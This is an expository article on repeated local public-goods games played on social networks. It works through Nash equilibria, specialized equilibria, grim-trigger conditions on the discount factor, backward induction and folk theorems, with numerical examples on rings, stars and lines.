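# Repeated local public-goods games on social networks

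## The contribution game and its single round

A local public-goods game is a game-theory model in which each person on a network decides whether to pay for something that benefits her neighbours. A good is public when nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and local when it benefits only a contributor's neighbours. For example, when a farmer tries a new crop, neighbouring farmers learn from her harvest without paying for the seed. In the repeated game, the same players make this decision every round on the same network, and each can base her choice on what her neighbours did earlier.

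Economists have long studied free riding, the temptation to enjoy a public good and let others provide it, and game theorists have long studied how two people who would not cooperate in a single meeting can do so when they meet repeatedly. Repeated public-goods games on networks combine these problems and complicate both, because each player interacts only with her neighbours, who have neighbours of their own. When the basic game is played once, nobody contributes. Players can always return to that outcome if cooperation breaks down in the repeated game, so any account of repetition has to start from the single round.

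### Players, links and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. The payoff is a number that combines the player's own gains and losses, and she prefers a higher payoff. In a single-round game, all players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices.

A network consists of the players and the links between pairs of them. Two linked players are neighbours, and player i's degree, d_i, is the number of neighbours she has. Links normally run both ways, so if Ann is Bea's neighbour, Bea is Ann's. One simple network is the ring, in which every player has exactly two neighbours. Another is the star, in which one player, the centre, is linked to everyone else, and the others, the leaves, are linked only to the centre.

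A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff she can get, given what the others do. It usually changes when the others change their actions. A dominant strategy is an action that is better than every alternative whatever the others do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict their actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else, so no player can gain by changing her action alone. The players may still all be worse off than they could be, because the definition doesn't rule out gains from several of them changing together.

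### The local contribution game

The basic game comes from Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin (2011), in *Collaboration in Social Networks*. Each player i either contributes (s_i = 1) or defects, which means that she does not contribute (s_i = 0). Contributing costs her X_i, a positive number that can differ between players. She receives 1 from each neighbour who contributes. Her payoff is therefore

π_i = −X_i s_i + Σ s_j,

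where the sum runs over her neighbours j. A player with three neighbours, two of whom contribute, gets 2 if she defects and 1.5 if she contributes at a cost of 0.5.

Her own action s_i appears only in the cost term, not in the sum over her neighbours' actions, because a contribution in this game benefits the contributor's neighbours but not the contributor. If she switches from defecting to contributing, her payoff changes by exactly −X_i, no matter how many neighbours she has or what they do. This is a loss for every positive cost, so defection is a dominant strategy for every player, and the game played once has a single Nash equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. Randomising does not help, because a player who contributes with probability p loses p times X_i on average.

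With two players and a cost below 1, this is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individually sensible choices leave both players worse off. The table below shows the payoffs for a cost of 0.5, with player A's first in each cell.

| | B contributes | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whichever column B chooses, A gets 0.5 more in the lower row. The same holds for B, so both get zero when each could have had 0.5. Dall'Asta and colleagues describe their game as an extension of the prisoner's dilemma to many players who interact only along the links of a fixed network. A player cannot contribute to one neighbour and withhold from another, which matters a good deal when players want to punish somebody.

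### What the players lose

To see when the no-contribution outcome is wasteful, add up the payoffs of all players. A contribution by player i costs her X_i and gives 1 to each of her d_i neighbours, so it changes the total by d_i − X_i. Summed over everyone, the total payoff is

Σ (d_i − X_i) s_i.

Player i's contribution changes the total payoff by d_i − X_i, so it raises the total whenever X_i is smaller than her degree d_i. Her own payoff changes by −X_i, because the whole benefit d_i goes to other players.

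In a ring of five players, each with a cost of 0.5, every contribution adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the total payoff. If all five contribute, each receives 2 from her neighbours and bears a cost of 0.5, for a payoff of 1.5 and a total of 7.5. In the single-round equilibrium each gets 0, so every player is 1.5 worse off than if all five had contributed.

Now suppose that all five contribute and one of them considers stopping. Her payoff would rise from 1.5 to 2, but her two neighbours would each fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and the total would fall from 7.5 to 6. Each of the others has the same incentive to stop. The argument holds at any cost between 0 and 2, although players gain less from full contribution as the cost rises. At a cost of 1.9, each gains only 0.1. Above 2, full contribution would leave everyone worse off than no contributions, and the equilibrium with no contributions is also the best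 outcome for the group.

If each player's cost is below her degree, full contribution gives every player a positive payoff, d_i − X_i, which is more than she gets in the single-round equilibrium. When players have different degrees, costs can be above some players' degrees and below others', and the group's total payoff is then a less reliable guide to what individuals would accept. In a star with a centre and three leaves, where everybody's cost is 1.5, the centre has degree 3 and each leaf has degree 1, so the centre's contribution adds 1.5 to the total and a leaf's subtracts 0.5. The total is therefore highest when only the centre contributes. But she then gets −1.5 while each leaf gets 1, so she would prefer that nobody contributed.

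### When contributors benefit from their own effort

Many local public goods also benefit the person who provides them. The farmer with the new crop learns from her own harvest as well. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, analysed games of this sort, and their model is the starting point for most later work on public goods in networks. Call it the effort game. Each player chooses an amount of effort e_i, which can be zero or any positive number, and her payoff is

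b(e_i + Σ e_j) − c e_i,

where the sum again runs over her neighbours. The function b gives the benefit from all the effort within her reach, her own included, and c is the cost of a unit of her own effort. More effort always brings more benefit, but with diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less than the one before. The first bit of effort is worth more than it costs.

A player with no help from anyone would keep adding effort until the next unit was worth exactly c. She would stop at the amount E, where b′(E) = c. A unit of effort from a neighbour benefits her as much as a unit of her own, so if her neighbours provide some effort, she adds only enough to bring the total to E. Her best reply is E minus her neighbours' effort, or zero if they already provide E or more. Game theorists call such actions strategic substitutes, meaning that the more one player does, the less her neighbour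 wants to do.

This behaviour requires both changes to the local contribution game, the benefit from one's own contribution and the diminishing returns. Suppose the only change were that a contributor also received 1 from her own contribution. Contributing would then change her payoff by 1 − X_i, again regardless of what her neighbours did. She would still have a dominant strategy, which is to contribute if her cost is below 1 and defect if it is above 1. Her neighbours' effort makes her own less worthwhile only when returns diminish.

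For example, let b(x) be twice the square root of x and let c be 1. Then E is 1. A player who provides 1 with no help gets a benefit of 2 at a cost of 1, for a payoff of 1. A player who provides nothing and has one neighbour providing 1 gets a payoff of 2. If two players with these payoffs share a link, any split of contributions that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium, including the two in which one player provides everything, because each player provides exactly what the other leaves short of 1.

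### Specialists and independent sets

In a specialized equilibrium, some players, called specialists, provide the full amount E and all others provide nothing. A group of players can be the specialists in such an equilibrium exactly when it is a maximal independent set, meaning that no two players in the group are linked and every player outside it has at least one neighbour inside it.

Suppose the specialists form a maximal independent set. No two specialists are neighbours, so each receives nothing from her neighbours and her best reply is E. Every other player has at least one specialist neighbour and so receives at least E, which makes zero her best reply. Everyone is playing a best reply, so this is an equilibrium. Conversely, if the specialists do not form a maximal independent set, either two of them are neighbours or some other player has no specialist neighbour. In the first case,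 each of the two already receives E from the other and would rather contribute nothing. In the second, the player receives nothing and would rather contribute E herself. The combination is not an equilibrium in either case.

Every network has such a set. We can find one by picking any player as a specialist, crossing out her neighbours, and repeating this with the remaining players until nobody is left. Since the procedure can start with anyone, each player is a specialist in some equilibrium, and a network with at least one link has more than one equilibrium. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, note that the number of these equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players. The ring of five has five specialized equilibria, each with two non-adjacent specialists.

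The same sets arise in the best-shot game, where players choose only whether to contribute. A player gets a benefit of 1 if she or any neighbour contributes, and contributing costs her between 0 and 1. She contributes exactly when none of her neighbours does, so the contributors in any equilibrium form a maximal independent set. The existence of specialists therefore depends on contributors wanting the good for themselves and needing it only once, not on players being able to choose fine gradations of effort.

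The guarantee that a specialized equilibrium exists also depends on links running both ways. Benefits often flow in one direction, for example from a town that cleans up a river to the towns downstream. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with three players in a circle, where the second benefits from the first, the third from the second and the first from the third. If the first provides E, the second stops, so the third has to provide, and then the first wants to stop. No specialized equilibrium exists, and the only equilibrium is for each player to provide half of E. Such failures seem to be the exception in large networks. If every possible one-way link is present with the same fixed probability, independently of the others, the probability that a specialized equilibrium exists approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

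### A star in the effort game

A star has two maximal independent sets, the centre alone and all the leaves. In the first, the centre provides the good for everyone, and in the second, every leaf provides it for herself and the centre free-rides on them.

Suppose there are three leaves and the benefit is the square-root function used above. When the centre provides, she gets 1 and each leaf gets 2, for a total of 7. When the leaves provide, each of them gets 1 and the centre, with three units of effort within reach, gets about 3.46, for a total of about 6.46. The group does slightly worse in the second case, even though the leaves together exert three times as much effort as the centre would have. This fits Bramoullé and Kranton's general point that specialization can be good for society when the contributors are collectively linked to many other players.

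The better outcome is also the more fragile one. Suppose the centre provides 1 but slips to 0.99. Each leaf makes up the missing 0.01, so the centre receives 0.03 from her three leaves and cuts back to 0.97. The leaves respond with 0.03 each, the centre drops to 0.91, and after a few more steps she provides nothing and the leaves provide everything. That outcome survives a similar slip. If one leaf drops to 0.99, the centre still receives 2.99, far more than she needs, so she stays at zero and the leaf goes back to 1.

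The second arrangement is protected because the free rider has more than one specialist next to her. Huang and colleagues prove that, on any network, an equilibrium of the effort game is stable, meaning that play returns to it after a small disturbance, only if it is specialized. They also show that a specialized equilibrium is stable if each free rider has at least two contributing neighbours. Some networks have no equilibrium that meets this condition. On the ring of five, for example, only one of the three free riders has two specialists beside her.

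### Two kinds of free riding

Economists use the term free riding for both games, but the behaviour differs. In the single-round equilibrium of the local contribution game, nobody gets a free ride because nobody contributes. Each player wants to benefit from her neighbours' contributions without contributing herself, so they all get zero. This is the game's only single-round equilibrium.

In a specialized equilibrium of the effort game, some players free-ride on the effort of others, the specialists. Each specialist gets as much as she would with no neighbours, and she would be worse off if she stopped. But a free rider gets the same benefit without the effort, and sometimes a larger one if several of her neighbours are specialists. Players therefore disagree about which equilibrium is best. In a linked pair, for example, each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other makes the effort.

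In both games the group gets less than it could, although the shortfall is less severe in the effort game. On the ring of five with the square-root benefit, a specialized equilibrium gives a total payoff of about 8.83, and an equilibrium in which all five players provide a third of a unit each gives about 8.33. The highest possible total is 15, which requires every player to provide three units, nine times her share in the equal-work equilibrium. No player would choose to provide that much in her own interest, because most of the benefit would go to her neighbours.

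In the local contribution game, a single round produces no contributions, so any contributions have to come from repetition. The effort game already yields some of the good in a single round, and repeated play could at most increase the amount or change how the work is shared.

### Well-connected players and new links

In the single-round effort game and its relatives, central players tend to contribute less than others, which is one of the better-known findings about games of this type. In a single round of the local contribution game, a player's position has no effect because everyone defects.

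Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, studied a more general version of the effort game, in which a unit of a neighbour's effort replaces only a fraction a of a unit of one's own. With E set to 1, a player's best reply is 1 minus a times her neighbours' total effort, or zero if that would be negative. The original effort game is the case a = 1. On the star with three leaves, when a is 0.2, the only equilibrium has the centre providing about 0.45 and each leaf about 0.91. The centre provides less because she has three neighbours helping her, while each leaf has one. When a is at least 1/3 but below 1, the only equilibrium has the centre providing nothing and each leaf providing 1. The centre providing all the effort is an equilibrium only when a = 1. If a were 0.99, each leaf would add 0.01 of its own effort, and the same unravelling would begin.

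This example illustrates a general result whose conditions are fairly demanding. Suppose that every neighbour of player i other than player j is also a neighbour of j. If a is below 1, then i provides at least as much as j in every equilibrium. For j to provide more, i would have to receive more help overall. Since j receives at least as much help from third parties as i does, i's additional help could come only from j's extra effort. But only a fraction a of that extra effort counts for i, which is too little to reverse the order. When a equals 1 and the two are neighbours, the argument fails, so the centre of a star can be the sole provider.

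Most pairs of players in a real network do not have neighbourhoods nested in this way, and for them a higher degree does not guarantee less effort. A player who is central in the sense of being in the middle of the network may not provide less either. On a line of five players with a = 0.3, the two end players provide about 0.84 each, their neighbours about 0.55, and the middle player about 0.67. The middle player provides more than the players on either side of her, despite having the same degree. This is because each end player has only one neighbour to rely on and so provides a lot. That neighbour can then provide less, which leaves the middle player with more to do. For small values of a, where everybody provides something, effort falls steadily with a measure of centrality due to the sociologist Phillip Bonacich. The version that applies here ranks a player higher if her neighbours have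 few other neighbours. For larger values, Bramoullé and Kranton describe what is known about position and effort as "still spotty".

Bramoullé and colleagues show that adding links to a network never raises the highest total effort in equilibrium. For example, in the star with three leaves at a = 1, the highest total is 3, reached when all three leaves provide. If two of the leaves are then linked, one can rely on the other, and the highest total falls to 2. The theorem covers only the highest total. Individual players may do more after a link is added, and the lowest equilibrium total can go up or down.

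Total effort is not the same as welfare. In the example just given, with the square-root benefit, the sum of payoffs rises from about 6.46 to 6.83, because the two leaves had been duplicating each other's work. A new link can also lower the total payoff. Suppose two separate stars have five leaves each, and both centres provide. The total payoff is 22. If a link joins the two centres, they cannot both be specialists, so at least one of them stops, and her five leaves have to provide for themselves. In the best equilibrium that remains, total effort rises from 2 to 6, while the total payoff falls to about 20.9. Cases like this are behind Bramoullé and Kranton's conclusion that a new link gives people more access to the good but weakens their incentive to provide it, so a society can be better off with some links missing.

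In a single round of the local contribution game, nobody contributes, and adding a link does not change this. The link does raise the payoffs the players could have had, because if the two players it connects both contributed, each would receive 1 more. Each additional link between players whose costs are below their degrees therefore adds 2 to the loss.

In *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2012) summarises this work as finding that, in a single round, central players contribute less and earn higher payoffs, and that adding links reduces contributions on average because players free ride. In his own model of repeated play, however, where the network determines who observes whom, central players contribute more.

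## How repetition and patience make contributing worthwhile

A contribution earns a player nothing in a single round, but if the same players meet again, her neighbours can make their later contributions depend on what she does now. Contributing can then be in her own interest if she cares enough about later rounds.

### The repeated game and the discount factor

The repeated game has rounds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no fixed last round. In each round, the players play the local contribution game, which is called the stage game. We assume for now that everyone sees all actions at the end of each round. A strategy specifies whether a player contributes next for every possible history of past actions.

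A player's payoff in the repeated game is

u_i = (1 − δ) Σ δ^t π_i(t),

where the sum runs over all rounds t and π_i(t) is her payoff in round t. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1, the weight she gives to the next round relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one round later and as 0.81 if it comes two rounds later. The factor 1 − δ in front turns the sum into a weighted average. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), a player who gets 1.5 in every round has a repeated-game payoff of 1.5, so repeated and single-round payoffs are on the same scale. Dall'Asta and colleagues use this formula, and so does Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*.

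Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in their course slides *Infinitely Repeated Games*, treat two interpretations of the discount factor δ as equivalent. Either the player is impatient and prefers a payoff now to the same payoff later, or she cares about all rounds equally but the game continues after each round only with probability δ. When both apply, the two factors multiply, so a player who weights the next round by 0.95 and expects it to happen with probability 0.9 has a discount factor of 0.855.

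Under the second reading, play reaches round t with probability δ^t, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). This is 2 rounds when δ is 0.5 and 10 when δ is 0.9. Experimenters usually create a discount factor by ending the game at random, which ties the discount factor to the length of the session. *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2025) compares this method with three others that separate the expected number of rounds from the discount factor.

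### The grim-trigger condition

The simplest strategy that rewards contributing is grim trigger. A player who uses it contributes from round 0 until someone she watches defects, and then defects forever. Suppose everyone uses it and watches everyone else. If all players conform, player i receives d_i from her neighbours and gives up X_i in every round, so her payoff is d_i − X_i.

If she defects instead, she still receives d_i in that round, because her neighbours have not yet reacted, and she saves her cost. From the next round on, nobody contributes. Contributing would then only cost her X_i, so she keeps defecting and gets 0. Her payoff from defecting is therefore (1 − δ)d_i, and she prefers to conform when

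d_i − X_i ≥ (1 − δ)d_i, that is, when δ ≥ X_i / d_i.

A player cannot do better by waiting to defect later, because the remaining game is the same in every round as long as everyone has contributed so far. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least X_i/d_i for every player i.

The same condition comes from comparing a one-time gain with a lasting loss. By defecting, player i gains X_i once and then loses d_i − X_i in every later round. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham outline a general check of this kind in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, using the largest gain M any player could get by deviating and the smallest loss m per round any player would suffer from the punishment. Patience of at least M/(M + m) is always enough, but it can be more than the players need, since M and m may belong to different people. On a star with four leaves, where the centre's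 cost is 3 and each leaf's is 0.5, the general check gives 3/3.5, or about 0.86. The exact condition gives 0.75 for the centre and 0.5 for the leaves, so 0.75 is enough for all of them.

No strategy can sustain full contribution at a lower δ than grim trigger. A player who never contributes always gets at least 0, so the worst punishment her neighbours can impose is to leave her with 0 forever, and grim trigger does this at the first opportunity. Full contribution therefore cannot be sustained at any level of patience when a player's cost exceeds her degree, because X_i/d_i is then above 1.

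Grim trigger makes full contribution possible but does not guarantee it. If everyone expects everyone else to defect in all rounds, defecting is still a best reply at any δ. Patient players can also sustain many outcomes between full contribution and universal defection. A player may also doubt that her neighbours would give up their gains from one another to punish her.

### The least connected player

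On a ring where everyone's cost is 0.5, each player has two neighbours, so the threshold for δ is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Conforming is worth 1.5. Defecting is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 at δ = 0.2, so full contribution fails, but it is worth only 1.4 at δ = 0.3, so full contribution holds. If δ is read as the probability that the game continues after each round, the threshold of 0.25 corresponds to an expected length of only 1.33 rounds.

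On a star with four leaves and the same cost, the centre needs a δ of 0.125, but each leaf needs 0.5. A leaf that defects gains 0.5 in that round and loses 0.5 in each later round, while the centre gains the same amount but loses 3.5 in each later round. If δ is 0.3, the centre would contribute in every round as long as the leaves did, but the leaves would not. When costs are equal, the player with the fewest neighbours therefore sets the threshold for full contribution.

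New links can lower this threshold because a player who defects would also lose the new neighbour's contribution. If the four leaves form two linked pairs, each leaf has two neighbours and needs a δ of only 0.25. In the single-round effort game, by contrast, a new link can lead a player to provide less.

Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, found a similar pattern in a game where players pass help along a network. Each player gives help in proportion to what she received in the previous round, and she cannot retaliate specifically against a neighbour who did not help her. In simulated networks of 200 players, where the cost of helping was a third of the benefit, players with few neighbours needed the highest probability of another round to make helping worthwhile. Little help flows through these players, so there is little disruption when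 they stop. Networks with a few highly connected players and many poorly connected ones therefore supported less cooperation than networks where everyone had about the same number of neighbours. In all of Masuda's numerical cases, once one player stopped helping, others also had reason to stop, until nobody helped.

### When punishment comes late

So far the neighbours have stopped contributing one round after a defection. Suppose instead that a defector receives her neighbours' contributions for L rounds, counting the round in which she first defects, before they all stop. The case L = 1 is the one above. She gets d_i for L rounds and 0 afterwards, for a payoff of (1 − δ^L)d_i. Conforming is worth at least as much when

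δ^L ≥ X_i / d_i.

Since δ is below 1, δ^L shrinks as L grows, so players need more patience. With L = 3, the threshold on the ring rises from 0.25 to the cube root of 0.25, about 0.63. The table gives the lowest δ at which each type of player conforms when her cost is 0.5.

| Rounds before punishment (L) | Ring player | Leaf of a star | Centre of a star with four leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
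| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Such delays arise when news has to travel. *Repeated Games Played in a Network* (Kinateder, 2006) studies games in which information moves one link per round. The cooperation that players can sustain then depends on the network's diameter, the largest distance between any two players. Benso constructs an equilibrium in which players keep playing as before while passing along the deviator's name, and punish her only afterwards. On a ring of five, passing the name along takes 14 rounds. If grim trigger started only then, a defector would receive contributions for 15 rounds, and the threshold would be about 0.91.

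A delay can also come from the game itself. Masuda describes an earlier model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which N players stand in a circle and each can help only the next one. Helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b. If one player stops, the next player stops a round later, and so on around the circle until the defector's own helper stops. The defector therefore receives help for N − 1 rounds, and cooperation requires δ^(N−1) to exceed c/b. When the cost is half the benefit, δ has to exceed 0.71 with three players and 0.93 with ten.

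Delay matters less if some neighbours react quickly. If neighbour j stops after L_j rounds, player i conforms when the sum of δ^(L_j) over her neighbours is at least X_i. On the ring, if one neighbour stops after one round and the other after three, the condition is δ + δ³ ≥ 0.5. This gives a threshold of about 0.42, compared with 0.63 when both stop after three rounds. Even if the second neighbour never reacted, a δ of 0.5 would be enough.

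Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, obtains a similar result in a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 per round if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A defector gets 4 if the other two cooperate and 2 if one of them also defects. When all players observe each other immediately, grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ is at least 1/3. Suppose instead that players 1 and 3 observe each other one round late, while player 2 observes both immediately. If player 1 defects, she gets 4, then 2 while only player 2 punishes her, and then 1 forever. The threshold rises to about 0.41. Even with longer delays and more players, it never exceeds 1/2, as long as at least one other player observes each player immediately.

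### A known last round

The argument for grim trigger requires that another round always be possible. Suppose instead that the game has ten rounds, and that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the tenth round, contributing can't affect later play, so everyone defects, whatever happened before. In the ninth, players know that everyone will defect in the tenth regardless of what they do now, so contributing earns nothing later and everyone defects again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, rules out contributions for any known number of rounds, even if players don't discount at all.

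On the ring with a cost of 0.5, players can sustain full contribution in a game that ends at random after an average of 1.33 rounds, but not in one that lasts exactly 1,000. Benoît and Krishna (1998) note in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that game theorists sometimes call this gap the finite horizon paradox.

People do not behave as backward induction predicts. CORE Econ's *Repeated interaction*, a textbook unit, reports an experiment in 16 cities where small groups played a public-goods game for ten rounds. Each participant had $20 per round, and every dollar contributed returned $0.40 to each group member, including the contributor. Average contributions ranged from about $8 to $14 in the first round and fell to between $1 and $9 by the tenth. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein has argued that people treat even short games with a known end as if they had none. Benoît and Krishna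 are unconvinced, partly because a model with no end gives little reason to expect the changes in behaviour that experimenters typically see near the end of a game. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in the course slides *Game Theoretic Analysis*, say that backward induction can be criticised on theoretical as well as empirical grounds.

Even an endless game does not always allow cooperation. Benoît and Krishna give a two-player example equivalent to a linked pair in the local contribution game with a cost of 0.6 and all payoffs multiplied by five. Its threshold is 0.6. The discount factor starts near 1 and declines towards 0.5 over the rounds. However slowly it declines, it eventually falls below 0.6, and from then on the players are too impatient to cooperate. Both players foresee this, so cooperation unravels from that point back to the first round, even though the game has no last round. If the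 payoff from defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, the threshold drops to 0.5. The discount factor stays above this, and cooperation is possible if the decline is slow enough.

### Stage games with several equilibria

Backward induction works in the local contribution game because the last round has only one equilibrium, so earlier play cannot affect it. When a stage game has several equilibria, players can agree to finish with a good one if everyone has kept to the plan and a bad one otherwise.

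The effort game has this feature. With the square-root benefit used earlier, any split of one unit of effort between two linked players is a single-round equilibrium. An equal split gives each player 1.5, while a player who provides the whole unit gets 1. If they play two rounds without discounting, they can agree to provide a full unit each in the first round, which gives each about 1.83 in that round. If both do so, they split one unit equally in the second round. If one of them deviates, she has to provide the whole unit in the second round.

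A player who provides nothing in the first round gets 2 instead of 1.83 in that round, but 1 instead of 1.5 in the last. Her total is 3, less than the 3.33 she gets by conforming, so she conforms. The punishment is also credible, because once her neighbour provides nothing in the last round, her best reply is to provide the whole unit.

The pair does best when each player provides two units, which gives each a payoff of 2. A player who provides nothing while the other provides two gets 2.83, so the temptation is larger here and the threat has to cover at least two closing rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, the players can each provide two units in the first 98 and split one unit equally in the last two, for an average payoff of 1.99. The number of closing rounds needed does not grow with the length of the game, so in a long game these rounds have almost no effect on the average.

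Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any that sufficiently patient players could sustain if the game never ended. The main condition, as they restated it in 1998, is that every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. In the effort game, this holds for everyone who has a neighbour, because each such player is a specialist in one equilibrium and a free rider in another.

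Contributing can be a loss in a single round even when contributors benefit from their own contributions. In an example from CORE Econ, four farmers can each pay $10 towards an irrigation project, and each contribution brings $8 to every farmer, including the contributor. A farmer loses $2 on her own contribution, so not contributing is dominant and the stage game's only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. If the game repeats every year with no known end, grim trigger would sustain full contribution at any discount factor δ of at least 1/12, since a farmer who defects gains $2 once and loses $22 in every later year. If the farmers knew which year was the last, nobody would contribute in any year.

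*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) showed that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs at the outset. In its three-player example, only player 3 starts with more than one equilibrium payoff: she can get either 2 or 3. The threat of ending on the lower payoff makes her willing to take an otherwise unattractive action in earlier rounds. Her action changes what player 2 can get, so the others can use it to reward or punish him. They can then influence player 1 in the same way. Without discounting, the game must last at least five rounds for player 2 to have more than one equilibrium payoff, and at least 19 for player 1.

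Smith proves that a player whom such a chain cannot reach gets her single-round equilibrium payoff in every equilibrium, however many rounds the game lasts. The chain cannot start in the local contribution game, because every player's only equilibrium payoff is 0.

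## Which outcomes the folk theorem allows on a network

Patient players can sustain many outcomes between full contribution and universal defection, such as some players contributing in every round and others only now and then. Under a folk theorem, every combination of payoffs that the players can produce is an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game if they are patient enough and each of them gets more than the others could force her down to.

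Binmore (2007) writes in *The Origins of Fair Play* that the folk theorem got its name because several game theorists formulated it independently in the early 1950s. Rasmusen (1992) explains that it has many versions because theorists can define an outcome, an equilibrium and the payoff of an endless game in different ways. The versions below use discounted payoffs and assume, as before, that everyone sees all actions. Benso asks on which networks such a theorem still holds when players see only their neighbours' actions.

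### Feasible payoffs and the minmax payoff

A payoff vector lists one payoff for each player. It is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoff vectors that can occur in a single round. In a linked pair where each player's cost of contributing is 0.5, the single-round vectors are (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 1), (1, −0.5) and (0, 0). If both players contribute in half of the rounds and neither does in the other half, each averages 0.25, so (0.25, 0.25) is feasible.

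In the local contribution game, feasible payoffs depend only on how often each player contributes. It makes no difference who contributes at the same time as whom, because each contribution has the same effect whatever the others do. If player i contributes a fraction p_i of the time, her average payoff is

v_i = −X_i p_i + Σ p_j,

where the sum runs over her neighbours. Every feasible vector comes from some choice of these fractions between 0 and 1.

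To contribute 60% of the time, a player needs a way to choose the rounds. Game theorists often assume public randomisation, in which everyone sees a random draw, such as a die roll, before each round, and the draw determines who should contribute. If the player tossed a coin in private instead, her neighbours could not tell whether a missing contribution was due to the coin or to cheating.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she responds as well as she can. In the local contribution game, it is 0 for every player, whatever the network and the cost of contributing, because the worst her neighbours can do to her is defect, and she can always defect too. She also gets 0 in the single-round equilibrium.

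A payoff vector is individually rational if it gives each player at least her minmax payoff. No equilibrium can give her less. The lecture notes *notes for repeated games* prove this by having her play a best reply in every round, which always earns her at least her minmax payoff. The condition applies to her average payoff, so she may well earn less in some rounds.

### Friedman's theorem

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses the threat that if anyone deviates from the agreed pattern, everyone will return to a single-round Nash equilibrium for good. That equilibrium gives each player i a payoff y_i. The theorem requires that the game have no known last round and that players be able to see deviations. For any feasible payoff vector that gives every player i strictly more than y_i, the repeated game then has an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs if δ is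 close enough to 1.

This equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning the strategies are best replies after every history, including those that should never occur. After a deviation, everyone expects the others to play the single-round equilibrium whatever happens, so nobody can gain by doing anything else. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria, although his strategies are subgame perfect.

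In the local contribution game, y_i is 0 for everyone, so patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector in which all payoffs are positive. No equilibrium gives anyone a negative payoff, so the only unsettled cases are those where somebody gets exactly 0.

The patience required is easy to calculate when each player contributes with the same probability in every round. If the draw tells player i to contribute and she refuses, she saves X_i in that round and loses v_i in every later round. Refusing does not pay if δv_i ≥ (1 − δ)X_i, that is, if

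δ ≥ X_i / (X_i + v_i).

With full contribution, v_i is d_i − X_i, and the condition reduces to the earlier one, δ ≥ X_i/d_i. A player who never has to contribute has no contribution to withhold, so she complies at any δ.

### What Fudenberg and Maskin added

Friedman's threat can be too weak in games where the others can push a player below her single-round equilibrium payoff. Suppose the two linked players could also damage each other's crops, and each attack lowered the attacker's payoff by 0.2 and the victim's by 1. In a single round neither would contribute or attack, and both would get 0, but the minmax payoff would now be −1. A folk theorem for this game has to cover outcomes such as (−0.4, −0.4), which results if each attacks the other a third of the time. Returning to the single-round equilibrium would raise both players' payoffs from −0.4 to 0, so threatening to do so cannot deter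 anyone from deviating.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, for two sufficiently patient players, every feasible payoff vector strictly above the minmax payoffs is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. After a deviation, each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the original pattern. A deviation during the punishment restarts it.

With three or more players, the proof requires a further premise, called full dimensionality. The set of feasible payoff vectors must have as many dimensions as there are players, so that one player's payoff can be raised or lowered slightly without changing anyone else's. The other players hold a deviator to her minmax payoff long enough to cancel her gain, and then all players switch to a pattern of play that gives each punisher a small bonus. If everyone's payoffs moved together, this bonus would also reward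 the deviator.

The folk theorem needs some such premise, as Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample shows. Three players each choose between two actions, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. The minmax payoff is 0, because two players can choose different actions so that the third cannot produce a match. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. Whatever the three plan to do in a round, at least one of them can secure an expected payoff of 1/4 in that round, and the others cannot punish her without losing as much themselves.

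Full dimensionality can fail in the local contribution game too. On a line of five players who each have a cost of 1, a contribution by either of the two players on the left gives the other exactly what it costs, so their joint payoff always equals the middle player's contribution frequency. The same is true of the two players on the right, so nobody can reward one pair without rewarding the other. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players therefore does not apply to this line, but Friedman's does. If the end players contribute half of the time, their neighbours 80% of the time and the middle player always, the payoffs along the line are 0.3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, and patient players can sustain them. Punishers need no bonuses, because universal defection is an equilibrium of the single round and holds everyone to the minmax payoff at once.

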